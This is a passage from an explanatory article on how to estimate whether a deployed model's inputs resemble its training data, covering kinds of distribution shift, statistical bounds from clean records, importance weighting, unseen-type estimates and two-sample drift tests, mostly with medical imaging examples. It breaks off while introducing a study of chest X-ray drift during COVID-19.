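# How to estimate whether an AI system's future inputs will resemble its training data

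## What it means for new inputs to resemble training data

Machine-learning models learn from examples, and developers test them on other examples held out of training. The test score predicts later performance only to the extent that later inputs resemble the test examples. *Distribution shift* is any difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. The size of a shift is hard to estimate, partly because two sets of inputs can be similar in one respect and different in another.

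Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network to detect pneumonia using chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They then tested it on new X-rays from Mount Sinai and on X-rays from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Their main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The network reached 0.80 at Mount Sinai and 0.72 at NIH. The difference was far larger for a doctor acting on its alarms. When the researchers set the alarm threshold separately for each hospital to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, 48% of the alarms were correct at Mount Sinai and 1.4% at NIH.

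Let X stand for an image and Y for the correct answer, which here is pneumonia or no pneumonia. The *training distribution* is the process that produced the Mount Sinai pairs of X and Y, treated as a probability distribution. This process includes the patients, the doctors who ordered the scans, the technicians and machines that took them, and the software that extracted labels from the radiologists' reports. The *deployment distribution* is the corresponding process where the system is used, in this case NIH. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, make the same distinction for medical images in general and warn that selection alone can make the two distributions differ. For example, doctors biopsy only skin lesions that already look suspicious, so a dataset of biopsied lesions misrepresents ordinary moles, even at the clinic that collected it.

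### Three kinds of shift

Any probability distribution over pairs factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X)

P(X, Y) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

In the upper line, an image appears with probability P(X), and a patient with that image has pneumonia with probability P(Y | X). In the lower line, a patient has pneumonia with probability P(Y), and the image is drawn from P(X | Y), the distribution of images from such patients. Both lines hold for every distribution, and they are useful for separating the parts that can change from the parts that stay the same.

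*Covariate shift* changes P(X) but not P(Y | X). *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, lists scanners from several manufacturers, differing imaging protocols and changing patient populations as causes. A chatbot would face covariate shift if its developers tuned it on questions from office workers and a school then gave it to twelve-year-olds. The topics and spelling would change, but we assume a good answer to any particular question would stay the same.

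*Prevalence shift*, also called label shift, changes P(Y) but not P(X | Y). When a screening model moves from a specialist clinic to general practice, a smaller share of the patients are sick, but the sick patients look the same as before. In a chatbot, Y could be the category of a message. If a counselling charity adopts an assistant that has to recognise users in a mental-health crisis, crisis messages might go from one in a thousand to one in twenty without reading any differently.

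*Concept shift* changes P(Y | X), so the same input now has a different correct answer. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* describes a model that learned to predict deaths from COVID-19 before there were vaccines and would dangerously overestimate the risk afterwards. Similarly, if a shop cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14, its chatbot's old reply to the same customer question becomes wrong. Unlabelled inputs alone cannot reveal such a change.

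Which of the three kinds of shift applies depends on what X contains. If the COVID-19 model had received each patient's vaccination status along with the scan, the vaccine would mostly have changed the mix of inputs, which is covariate shift. Similarly, if a shop includes its current refund policy in its chatbot's instructions, a change in the policy becomes a change in the inputs. Researchers classify new scanners differently. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, count a new scanner as covariate shift, whereas Castro and colleagues use a separate category, acquisition shift, for cases where the anatomy is the same and only the measurement differs. The separate category has some merit, since a faint smudge may mean disease on a sharp scanner and noise on a poor one, in which case P(Y | X) has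 changed too.

Prevalence shift also changes P(Y | X) for every image that leaves the diagnosis uncertain. It multiplies the odds of disease given the image by the same factor for all images, which is the new odds of disease in the population divided by the old odds. Concept shift follows no such rule, and where two hospitals label by different standards, Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy and think someone may have to relabel part of the data.

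All three kinds were probably present between Mount Sinai and NIH. Patients at Mount Sinai were 63 years old on average, compared with 47 at NIH, and most of their X-rays were taken with portable machines, which hospitals use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. Mount Sinai's labelling software also used a looser standard, counting a report as positive when the radiologist explicitly raised pneumonia as a possibility. Such mixtures are common in practice, according to *Distribution Shift*, a documentation page for the data-checking software library DataEval.

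Which kind of shift dominates still matters, because the repairs differ. Roschewitz and colleagues point out that lightly adjusting a model's output probabilities can often fix a prevalence shift, but may make those probabilities much worse if the real cause is a new scanner. The two causes can also change the outputs in similar ways, so the outputs may not show which repair to use.

### What a change in prevalence does to an alarm

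When prevalence falls, an alarm can lose most of its value even if the model and the images within each class stay the same. Suppose a test with 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of true cases) and 90% specificity (it clears 90% of non-cases) is applied to 1,000 patients.

| | Prevalence 30% | Prevalence 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 300 | 50 |
| Correct alarms | 270 | 45 |
| False alarms | 70 | 95 |
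| Share of alarms that are correct | 79% | 32% |
| Share of all-clears that are correct | 95% | 99% |

An alarm from this test multiplies the odds of disease by 0.9/0.1, or nine. Odds of 3 to 7 become 27 to 7, and odds of 1 to 19 become 9 to 19. A model that had learned to assign a probability of 79% to its alarms would keep doing so in the new clinic, where the correct probability is 32%.

Overall accuracy is 90% in both columns, so anyone who tracked only accuracy would notice no change. Accuracy stays the same here because sensitivity equals specificity, but it usually changes with prevalence. In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) trained networks on 30 medical image tasks and scored them on test sets with equal class sizes. They then resampled the deployment data until the most common class was up to ten times as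 frequent as the rarest. In networks without any correction, accuracy differed from its test value by as much as 0.18, and the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct, differed by as much as 0.46. The decision thresholds they had tuned on the balanced data were no longer the best ones. AUROC did not change, because it compares one sick patient with one healthy patient regardless of how many there are of each. Their proposed correction needs only an estimate of the new prevalence, but among 53 published works that used the same datasets, they found only one that explicitly mentioned recalibration.

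In the pneumonia case, suppose the Mount Sinai network had kept its sensitivity of 95% and its specificity of 43%, and only the prevalence had fallen, to 1.2%. By the same arithmetic, about 2% of its alarms would have been correct, compared with the 1.4% that Zech and colleagues observed. The lower prevalence therefore explains nearly all of the fall in the share of correct alarms from 48%, and the drop in specificity to about 18% explains the rest. This split is rough because part of the gap in prevalence comes from the looser labelling. A change in prevalence alone would not have lowered the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.72, so the images within each class, or the standard for labelling them, must also have differed.

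### Shifted populations and single unusual inputs

Distribution shift is a difference between two populations of inputs. An *off-distribution input*, often called "out-of-distribution" or "OOD" in the literature, is a single input of a kind that the training distribution rarely or never produces. Either can occur without the other.

Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, show how a population can shift even when every image in it resembles the training data. They used 130,486 photographs of the retina and trained a model to grade diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to blood vessels in the eye. The model's sensitivity for cases that need a referral was 0.66 overall but ranged from 0.50 to 0.79 across ethnic groups. The lowest figure is imprecise because that group had only about 1% of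 the images. Among White patients, a much larger group, sensitivity was 0.54. If that figure held at a clinic with only White patients, sensitivity there would be 0.54 instead of 0.66, even though the training data contained thousands of photographs like each one the clinic took. Koch and colleagues conclude that conventional outlier detectors, which look for images that are improbable under the original distribution, are unsuited to such shifts.

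Conversely, a model can receive an unusual input even when the population hasn't changed. Suppose one in every hundred thousand images in a hospital's archive is a knee X-ray misfiled as a chest X-ray, both before and after deployment. The two distributions are identical, so a test on a whole batch would correctly pass, but the model will still receive a knee X-ray eventually. DataEval makes the related point that a handful of real anomalies can go undetected in a batch because the ordinary inputs dilute their effect. A chatbot's operator likewise has to worry about both a week in which familiar homework questions crowd out everything else and a single request in a language the model has hardly seen.

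### Why resemblance needs a definition

Resemblance can be defined geometrically, by whether a new input lies among the training examples or outside them. The usual formal test uses the *convex hull* of the training set, which is the set of all weighted averages of its points. For dots on a sheet of paper, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Many researchers call prediction inside the hull interpolation and prediction outside it extrapolation, and expect models to do worse when they extrapolate.

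Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) that this test puts almost every new input outside the hull of the training data. They start from a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points spread evenly through a ball of d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost surely falls inside the hull of the earlier points if there are more than 2^(d/2)/d of them, and almost surely falls outside if there are fewer. At 100 dimensions the threshold is about 11 trillion points. The pneumonia network took images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 dimensions, for which the threshold has more than 7,500 digits. Real images are not spread evenly through a ball, so these figures are only a guide. But the researchers found the same pattern in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, when they described each photograph by features from a trained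 network. Using 10 of the 512 features, 90% of test images lay inside the training hull. With 20 features the share was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%.

An appendix to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that new points fall outside the convex hull of the training data even when they come from the same distribution, because the volume of a high-dimensional object concentrates near its boundary. In a 100-dimensional ball, the outermost 5% of the radius holds more than 99% of the volume. Networks classify many images outside the hull correctly, so hull membership is a poor sign of whether a model will work.

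Whether new images lie inside the training hull also depends on how the images are described. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, took the activity in a network's last hidden layer and compressed it with an autoencoder, a second network that learns to reduce data to a few numbers and reconstruct it from them. In that smaller space, most test samples lay inside the hull. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that image classification still requires significant, though limited, extrapolation in a 64-dimensional feature space. I see no contradiction, since the same photograph can be inside the hull under one description and outside it under another. Bonnasse-Gahot also agrees with Balestriero and colleagues that the hull does not seem to be the right criterion.

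A usable comparison requires a *representation* (the list of numbers that stands for each input), a distance between such lists, and a *reference set* of past inputs. The representation determines which differences can appear. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital an X-ray came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai, partly by using the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image. The two hospitals' images hardly overlap in a representation that preserves such marks, but they might overlap a great deal in one that kept only the state of the lungs.

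Roschewitz and colleagues measured how the choice of representation affects which shifts a test detects. One representation was the diagnostic model's output probabilities, and the others were features from image encoders, including *self-supervised* ones, which learn from images without labels. Comparing outputs worked best for changes in prevalence, but it caught fewer than 5% of the changes in the share of female patients in chest X-rays. For changes of scanner in mammography, with batches of 250 examinations, it caught 25%, while features from trained encoders caught at least 80%. Features found fewer than half of the prevalence shifts, so the researchers used both. A more sensitive representation isn't necessarily better, because a shift that a test can detect may not harm performance.

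The choice of distance measure also matters, though less obviously. Suppose the reference set holds scans of adults and of infants, which form two separate clusters. An input halfway between the clusters is close to the average of the whole set but resembles nothing in it. DataEval describes a measure that avoids this problem. It takes the mean distance from a new input to its nearest neighbours in the reference set (ten by default) and compares that with the distances between reference inputs.

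### What to compare new inputs with

Comparing new inputs with the training data tests whether the model is receiving the kinds of input it learned from. However, training data are often unusual by design. For example, developers may even out the class sizes, which Castro and colleagues note creates a prevalence shift. Networks also tend to be more confident on examples they trained on than on new ones, so comparing outputs can indicate a shift when the population has not changed.

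To check whether a system's measured performance still applies, developers can compare new inputs with validation data, the separate examples on which they measured that performance, instead of training data. Roschewitz and colleagues recommend this type of reference set. In their experiments, comparing 500 recent images with at most 2,000 reference images was enough to detect most shifts and identify their kind.

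Comparing new inputs with last month's is a convenient way to check whether something has just changed, such as a scanner's software, but it is a poor way to detect slow change. If prevalence falls from 30% to 5% by one percentage point a month, each month looks much like the one before, yet over those 25 months the share of correct alarms in the worked example falls from 79% to 32%. The comparison also wouldn't reveal that a hospital had been unlike the training data from its first day of use.

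For a chatbot the choice is harder, because several bodies of text could count as the training data. A language model first learns from a large general collection (pretraining) and then from smaller, more specific material (finetuning). *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of work on language models, notes that a shift can arise between any two stages, and that it is very difficult to work out how test data relate to the pretraining collections, which are large and often not public. It also found that a growing share of studies assumed a shift without examining how the test data related to the training data. An operator who cannot inspect the training text can still compare this month's conversations with the ones behind an earlier evaluation. That comparison helps show whether the evaluation still applies, but not whether the model learned from anything similar.

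## What theory says past inputs can tell us

Past performance is most informative when past and future inputs are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of the same inputs is equally probable. Independent draws from one unchanging distribution meet this condition. With such draws, even a record with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate.

### From a clean record to a failure rate

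If a system fails on each input with probability p, the chance that it handles n independent inputs without failing is (1 − p)^n. When p is 0.1% and n is 3,000, that chance is about 5%. A higher failure rate would make 3,000 inputs without a failure even less likely, so if we observe this, we can reject rates above 0.1% with 95% confidence. For other values of n, the limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications. By this rule, 100 operations without a death are compatible with a death rate of 3%.

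The 95% is not the probability that the system is safe, because calculating that probability also requires a judgement formed before the record began. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) starts from a prior judgement of the probability that a self-driving vehicle's software has no dangerous fault, and assumes the worst about everything else. If that probability is 92%, one year without a mishap gives 95% confidence in about five more years without one. If it is 50%, the same year gives that confidence for only about ten weeks, and if it is 10%, for about two weeks. These figures assume a fleet of constant size that keeps making the same kinds of trip in the same environments.

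Now let a share q of future inputs be of a kind that never occurred in the record, while the other inputs keep their old mix. The record puts no limit on the failure rate for the new kind, so in the worst case the system fails on all of it. The limit on the overall failure rate becomes:

(1 − q) · 3/n + q

With 3,000 clean cases and q = 2%, the limit rises from 0.1% to about 2.1%. Even three million clean cases would only lower it to 2.0%. To keep the limit at 0.2% with 3,000 cases, someone would have to know that at most 0.1% of future inputs will be of a new kind.

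The worst case may be far too pessimistic. If the system failed on only a tenth of the new inputs, the limit would be about 0.3%. But the record contains no evidence for the one-tenth figure, so that evidence has to come from new tests or from understanding how the system works.

A kind of input that occurred only a few times causes a milder form of the same problem. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) studies it for the systems that shut down nuclear reactors in an emergency. In the paper's worked example, a system passes 3,000 tests across five classes of event, but one class accounts for only six of the tests. If that class makes up 0.2% of real events, as it did in the tests, the limit on the failure rate is 0.1%. If its share rises to 10.2%, the limit rises to about 4%. Another 300 tests of that class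 without a failure would bring the limit back down to about 0.2%, so testers who know which class might grow can offset most of the increase with a modest amount of testing.

### Bounding the error on a new population

The calculation with q treats new kinds of input as unrelated to the old ones. In practice a model often carries over much of what it learned, and it would be useful to know how much from the inputs alone. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a limit of this sort for classifiers that answer yes or no. They call the training distribution the *source* and the deployment distribution the *target*. Leaving out a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the number of unlabelled inputs grows, their bound is:

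target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

The source error is how often the classifier is wrong on the training distribution, which developers can estimate from held-out examples.

The divergence d measures how much the source and target inputs differ in ways that affect the kind of classifier in use. Let H be the set of classifiers the developers might have chosen, such as all networks of a given design. Any two classifiers in H disagree with each other on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs, and d is twice the largest gap between those two fractions across all pairs. Estimating d requires no labels, because it compares classifiers only with one another.

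The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H achieves. We call that classifier h*. If λ is large, no classifier in H does well on both populations, so good results on the source are no reason to expect good results on the target.

The proof starts with the target inputs that our classifier gets wrong. On each of these, either h* is wrong too or the two classifiers disagree, so the target error is at most the target error of h* plus the rate of disagreement on the target. By the definition of d, that rate is at most ½d higher than the rate of disagreement on the source. The classifiers can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement on the source is at most the sum of their source errors. Adding these up gives the bound. With invented figures of 5% for the source error, 10% for ½d and 4% for λ, the target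 error is at most 19%.

To approximate the divergence, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. If the classifier does no better than chance, the estimated divergence is zero. If it separates them perfectly, ½d is 1 and the bound exceeds 100%, so it doesn't limit the error. A bound this high doesn't mean the model will fail. A classifier can separate the Mount Sinai and NIH chest X-rays almost perfectly, yet the pneumonia model still did well above chance at NIH.

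Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues tested the theory on Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics, kitchenware and clothing, where the task was to decide whether a review was favourable. They say they had far too little data for the bound to give meaningful numbers. But when they tested on clothing reviews, training on kinds of product with a larger estimated divergence from clothing led to more errors. I would therefore treat the divergence as a rough guide to which new population is riskier, not as an estimate of the error rate.

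λ is harder to estimate because it includes the error of h* on the target, which nobody can measure without target labels. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues remark that anyone with enough of these labels to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a classifier from elsewhere. For the reviews, they assumed that λ was negligible because a classifier that looks for words of praise should work for any product. That is a sensible judgement about language, but they did not measure it from unlabelled reviews.

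Choosing a different H does not avoid the difficulty. A richer set of classifiers is more likely to contain one that works well on both populations, which lowers λ, but it also contains more pairs of classifiers that might disagree, which raises d.

A newer bound has a similar gap. *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift* (Landers, 2026) gives a limit on how much a fixed model's average error can vary while its inputs drift. The main term is large when the inputs move in directions the model's output is sensitive to, and developers can reduce it by making the model less sensitive in those directions. That does not control the remainder, which covers how correct answers vary from one input to another. Landers suggests addressing the remainder with labels, adaptation or a richer model.

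### Same inputs, opposite answers

A small example makes it clear why unlabelled inputs cannot settle the matter. Suppose a hospital has a large archive of labelled scans and then buys a new scanner. Of the first 1,000 new scans, 300 show a faint ring that appears nowhere in the archive. There are two possibilities:

- In world A, the ring is a harmless effect of the new scanner, and all 300 patients are healthy.
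- In world B, the ring is an early sign of disease that the old scanner was too coarse to show, and all 300 patients are ill.

The archive and the 1,000 new scans are the same in both worlds, so any method that uses only these data must give the same answers in both. If it classifies all 300 patients as healthy, it makes no errors on them in world A and 300 in world B. If it classifies half of them as healthy, it makes 150 errors in each. The errors in the two worlds always add up to 300, so no method can guarantee fewer than 150 errors in both. A biopsy of a few patients with the ring would help, but more unlabelled scans would not.

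Both worlds also satisfy the definition of covariate shift, because no scan with a ring occurred before and so no correct answer has changed.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) turns this kind of construction into general results. It considers methods that receive labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs, and asks which assumptions guarantee a good classifier for the target. A small divergence together with a small λ is enough, as the bound above implies, but covariate shift cannot replace either condition. If covariate shift holds with only one of the two, then for any method and any number of examples, there is a way of assigning correct answers that gives the method at least an even chance of being wrong on half or more of the target inputs.

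Failure is more surprising when the divergence is small, because the two sets of inputs look alike. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues give an example using points on a line, which can be pictured as marks on a ruler. The training inputs lie at the odd millimetre marks, where the correct answer is always "no", and the new inputs lie at the even marks, where it is always "yes". Any stretch of the ruler contains about the same share of each set, so the measured divergence is tiny. But a classifier that divides the ruler at a single point and learns from the odd marks will answer "no" almost everywhere, so it will be wrong about nearly every new input.

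Real tasks seldom alternate like this, and Ben-David, Luu and colleagues accept that adaptation works in practice. The theorems show that similar-looking inputs alone cannot guarantee that it will. A guarantee also requires an assumption about how the new answers relate to the old ones, such as a radiologist's judgement that a ring of that shape is an artefact. Such a judgement may be very reliable for a well-understood scanner, but it is harder to make for a chatbot whose new requests could be about anything.

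### Reweighting the old examples

If the correct answers do carry over, developers can use old labelled examples to estimate performance on a new mix of inputs. The method is *importance weighting*. It gives each old example x a weight equal to its probability in deployment divided by its probability in training:

w(x) = P_deployment(x) / P_training(x)

The average error over the old examples, counted with these weights, is then an estimate of the error in deployment.

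Suppose a model has made 45 errors on 900 scans of adults and 20 errors on 100 scans of children. Its overall error rate is 6.5%. A new clinic sees equal numbers of adults and children, whose scans otherwise look like those in the record. Each recorded adult scan gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each recorded child's scan gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted error rate is 12.5%, halfway between the 5% for adults and the 20% for children.

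The estimate now depends heavily on 100 scans, so it is less certain than an ordinary average over 1,000. The usual measure of this loss is the *effective sample size*, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 360, so the weighted estimate is about as precise as one from 360 unweighted scans. If 99% of the new patients were children, the effective sample size would be about 102.

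This formula concerns the precision of an average. A worst-case bound can reduce the effective number of tests much further. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, a class with six of the 3,000 tests grew to 10.2% of events. The formula would give an effective sample size of about 500, but the simplest version of their bound counts only 59 tests, because every failure might belong to that class.

Weighting also requires *overlapping support*, which means that every kind of input that can occur in deployment must have had some chance of occurring in training. If the record contained no children, the weight for a child's scan would involve division by zero, and there would be no scan to apply it to. Having very little overlap is not much better. With one child among 1,000 scans, that child's weight would be 500, and half of the estimate would depend on whether the model read that one scan correctly.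 Ben-David, Luu and colleagues similarly note that their counterexamples still hold if the training distribution gives the missing inputs a very small probability.

With images or text, nobody knows the two probabilities in the formula. Practitioners often estimate their ratio by training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones and converting its output into odds. This works when the two sets overlap substantially. When the classifier can separate them almost perfectly, as with the X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH, most old examples get weights near zero and a few get very large ones. A representation that leaves out hospital markings would give steadier weights, but only someone who knows the task can tell whether it also leaves out something that matters.

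Developers can also use the same weights to train a new classifier, but Ben-David, Luu and colleagues show that this can do harm. It can also help. Suppose the old inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct answer is "yes" up to 0.7, "no" from 0.7 to 0.9, and "yes" above 0.9. The classifier has a single cut-off, answering "yes" below it and "no" above it. All the new inputs lie above 0.9. Ordinary training puts the cut-off at 0.7, where it makes the fewest errors on the old data, and gets every new input wrong. Weighted training considers only the old examples above 0.9, so it moves the cut-off to 1 and gets every new input right.

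In a second version of this example, the correct answer for the new inputs is "no", so ordinary training is always right and weighted training is always wrong. The developer can't tell the two versions apart from the available data. The second version involves concept shift, since the correct answer for inputs above 0.9 has changed, but the researchers get the same result without concept shift by interleaving old and new points as on the ruler.

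*Weighted conformal prediction* applies the weights to individual predictions. Ordinary conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, say 90%, when old and new inputs are exchangeable. For each of a set of labelled examples, it scores how badly the model's prediction fits the correct answer, and it finds the cut-off that about 90% of the scores fall below. For a new input, it keeps every answer whose score is under that cut-off. The weighted version gives each old score its importance weight when finding the cut-off, so examples resembling the new population have more influence.

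Weighted conformal prediction needs the same conditions as any other importance weighting. The relationship between inputs and correct answers must stay the same, past inputs must cover the range of new ones, and the weights must be accurate. The new input also has a weight, and if it is more than a tenth of the total, the 90% prediction set has to include every possible answer, which is correct but not useful. The set contains the correct answer at least 90% of the time on average over the new population, so it may do so less often for a particular kind of patient or request.

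### How often an unseen type will appear

So far we have assumed a value for q, the share of future inputs of a new kind. When the source of inputs is stable, we can use past inputs to estimate something close to it. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) illustrates the problem with an urn of coloured balls. After n draws, the task is to estimate the probability that the next ball has a colour not yet drawn. The *Good–Turing estimate* of this probability is the number of colours drawn exactly once, divided by n. I. J. Good and Alan Turing arrived at it while trying to break the Enigma cipher in the Second World War, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022).

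A ball whose colour appeared only once among the n draws matches none of the other n − 1 balls. If the order of the draws doesn't matter, the last ball was as likely as any other to be one of these unmatched balls. Their share of the n balls therefore estimates the chance that a draw produces a new colour after n − 1 others. When n is large, one more draw changes that chance little, so the same share also estimates the chance that the next ball has a new colour.

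The following numbers are invented. A clinic sorts 10,000 retinal scans into types by camera, image quality and visible disease. Five types occur only once, so the estimated chance that the next scan is of an unseen type is 5/10,000, or 0.05%. A company sorts 10,000 chat requests by task and subject. It finds 2,500 types that occur only once, so the estimated chance for its next request is 25%. In the next 1,000 inputs, the clinic should expect at most about one scan of an unseen type, and the company should expect somewhat fewer than 250 such requests, because some of the new types will appear more than once.

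*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that, for the worst-case distribution, the estimate's expected squared error from n inputs is between 0.6080/n and 0.6179/n. With 10,000 inputs, the typical error is then about 0.8 percentage points. That would hardly affect the company's 25%. For the clinic, 0.8 points is far more than the estimate, although the actual error is probably much smaller when so few types are rare. Even so, the clinic's count of 5 is small and could easily have been 2 or 10 by chance.

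The system may handle an unseen type correctly. Every type was new when it first arrived, so if the assistant handled all 10,000 requests correctly, it also handled thousands of types the first time they appeared. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of about 0.03% on its failure rate. That bound already covers unseen types, so there is no reason to add the Good–Turing figure of 25%. The Good–Turing figure matters more if the 10,000 requests were training data, because a model's success on examples it learned from is weak evidence about types it has never seen, and a quarter of future requests would be of such types. It also matters if people trust the assistant because a reviewer has approved its answer to each known type.

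The estimate depends heavily on how someone divides inputs into types. Here are the same 10,000 invented requests under three definitions:

| What counts as one type | Types seen once | Estimated chance that the next request is of an unseen type |
|---|---|---|
| Identical wording | 9,400 | 94% |
| Same task and subject | 2,500 | 25% |
| Same broad topic, such as health or travel | 0 | 0% |

The same is true of scans. No two photographs of a retina match pixel for pixel, so if only identical images counted as the same type, the clinic's estimate would be 100% instead of 0.05%. Comparing the clinic with the company is therefore meaningful only if their types are comparable. A sensible standard is that the system should perform about equally well on all inputs of one type. Bishop and Povyakalo rely on a similar idea when they extend their method to classes of program input. Specialists can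 probably list most of the features of a retinal scan that affect performance, but a small change in the wording of a chat request may or may not affect it, and the developer has to test the system to find out.

The calculation also assumes independent draws. If one user sends the same odd request three times, that type of request no longer counts as seen once, and the estimate comes out too low for the next user. Counting each type at most once per user reduces this problem.

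Finally, the source has to stay the same. The guarantees in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) assume independent draws from a single distribution. With 10,000 such draws, there is at most a 5% chance that the true share of unseen types exceeds its expected value by more than 1.7 percentage points. That guarantee no longer applies once the clinic buys a different camera or the company opens its assistant to schools. The singletons in the old data reflect types that were already arriving, though rarely. They carry no information about types the old source could not produce, which are the inputs q stands for in the worst-case limit.

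## Statistical tests that compare batches of inputs

An operator can use the unlabelled inputs that a system receives each day to check whether their source has changed. A *two-sample test* compares a batch of new inputs with a batch of past ones. It gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both batches came from the same distribution.

### How a two-sample test works

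Suppose a hospital wants to know whether this month's chest X-rays resemble the ones it used to validate a model. It takes 200 validation images as the reference set and 200 new images as the *window*. A neural network turns each image into a representation, and the hospital uses these to compute a statistic, a single number that is large when the two batches differ. The simplest statistic is the distance between the two batches' average representations.

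Averages can miss a difference. If every old image has a brightness of 0.5, while half of the new ones have 0.3 and half have 0.7, the average brightness is 0.5 in both batches. Recording the square of the brightness as well reveals the change, because the average square is 0.25 for the old images and 0.29 for the new ones. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) extends this idea. A function φ turns each representation into a longer list of such derived numbers, and MMD measures how far apart the averages of these lists are:

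MMD² = ‖ average of φ(x) over old inputs − average of φ(y) over new inputs ‖²

This quantity also equals the average similarity between pairs of old inputs, plus the average similarity between pairs of new inputs, minus twice the average similarity between an old input and a new one. With a suitable φ, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, but detecting a small difference may take a great many inputs.

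Two random batches from the same source always differ a little, so the hospital can use a *permutation test* to find out how large the MMD would be by chance alone. If nothing has changed, the labels "old" and "new" are arbitrary, and shuffling them should give similar values of MMD. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, pooled 200 old and 200 new images, divided the 400 at random into two groups of 200, and recomputed the statistic. They did this 999 times for each test. If b of the shuffles give a value at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (1 + b)/1,000. With b = 12 it is 0.013, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test raises an alarm.

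Shuffling individual images is valid only if the images are independent. If one patient contributed ten nearly identical scans, all ten would be in the same original batch, but shuffling would scatter them across both groups, and the test would raise too many false alarms. For their mammography data, Roschewitz and colleagues kept one examination per patient and sampled whole examinations.

A larger window of inputs makes a given difference easier to detect but takes longer to fill. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) tested this with aerial photographs from different collections. Detection generally improved as the window grew from 16 to 64 images, although one test already did well with 16. Detectors that score one image at a time gave a result sooner, but with the same classifier they separated the two collections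 only moderately, with AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.77.

### Training a classifier to tell old from new

The kind of classifier that Ben-David and colleagues trained to estimate divergence can also serve as a two-sample test if the operator measures its accuracy on held-out inputs.

Suppose the classifier is right on 530 of 1,000 held-out inputs, half of them old and half new. Guessing would give 500 correct answers on average, with a standard error of √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 15.8, so the classifier's score is 1.9 standard errors above chance. Guessing would do that well about 3% of the time, so the result is significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level.

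The accuracy also gives a rough idea of the size of the shift. In the bound by Ben-David and colleagues, 53% corresponds to an estimated ½d of about 0.06, which is small. The number of standard errors also depends on the sample size. With 100,000 held-out inputs, the same 53% would be 19 standard errors above chance, and even 50.5% would be more than three. A busy chatbot may receive that many requests in a day, so its operator could find a statistically significant difference between almost any two days. A small clinic, however, may wait months for enough scans to detect a change that matters.

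Roschewitz and colleagues point out that this method requires a new classifier for every batch, which makes it expensive for continuous monitoring.

### Comparing the model's outputs

*Black-box shift detection* represents each input by the deployed model's output for it. The operator runs the model on both batches and compares the predicted probabilities for each class, usually with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This test finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 80% of old images but 65% of new ones have a predicted pneumonia probability below 0.2, the gap at 0.2 is 15 percentage points.

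A model with 14 outputs needs 14 such tests. If the tests were independent and each used a threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm when nothing had changed would be 51%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.0036 here and keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton compared the output test with MMD on image features in 2019, and later medical studies have used versions of both. Each catches shifts that the other tends to miss. With 1,000 chest X-rays per batch, Roschewitz and colleagues detected an average of 60% of shifts using outputs, 88% using features and close to 100% using both.

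### Chest X-rays before and after COVID-19

COVID-19 gave researchers a large natural shift to study. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used 239,235 chest radiographs that a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada, took between January 2016 and December 2020. From March 2020, a previously uncommon pattern of hazy patches in both lungs became much more frequent. Visits for other diseases fell at the same time, partly because of public health rules.

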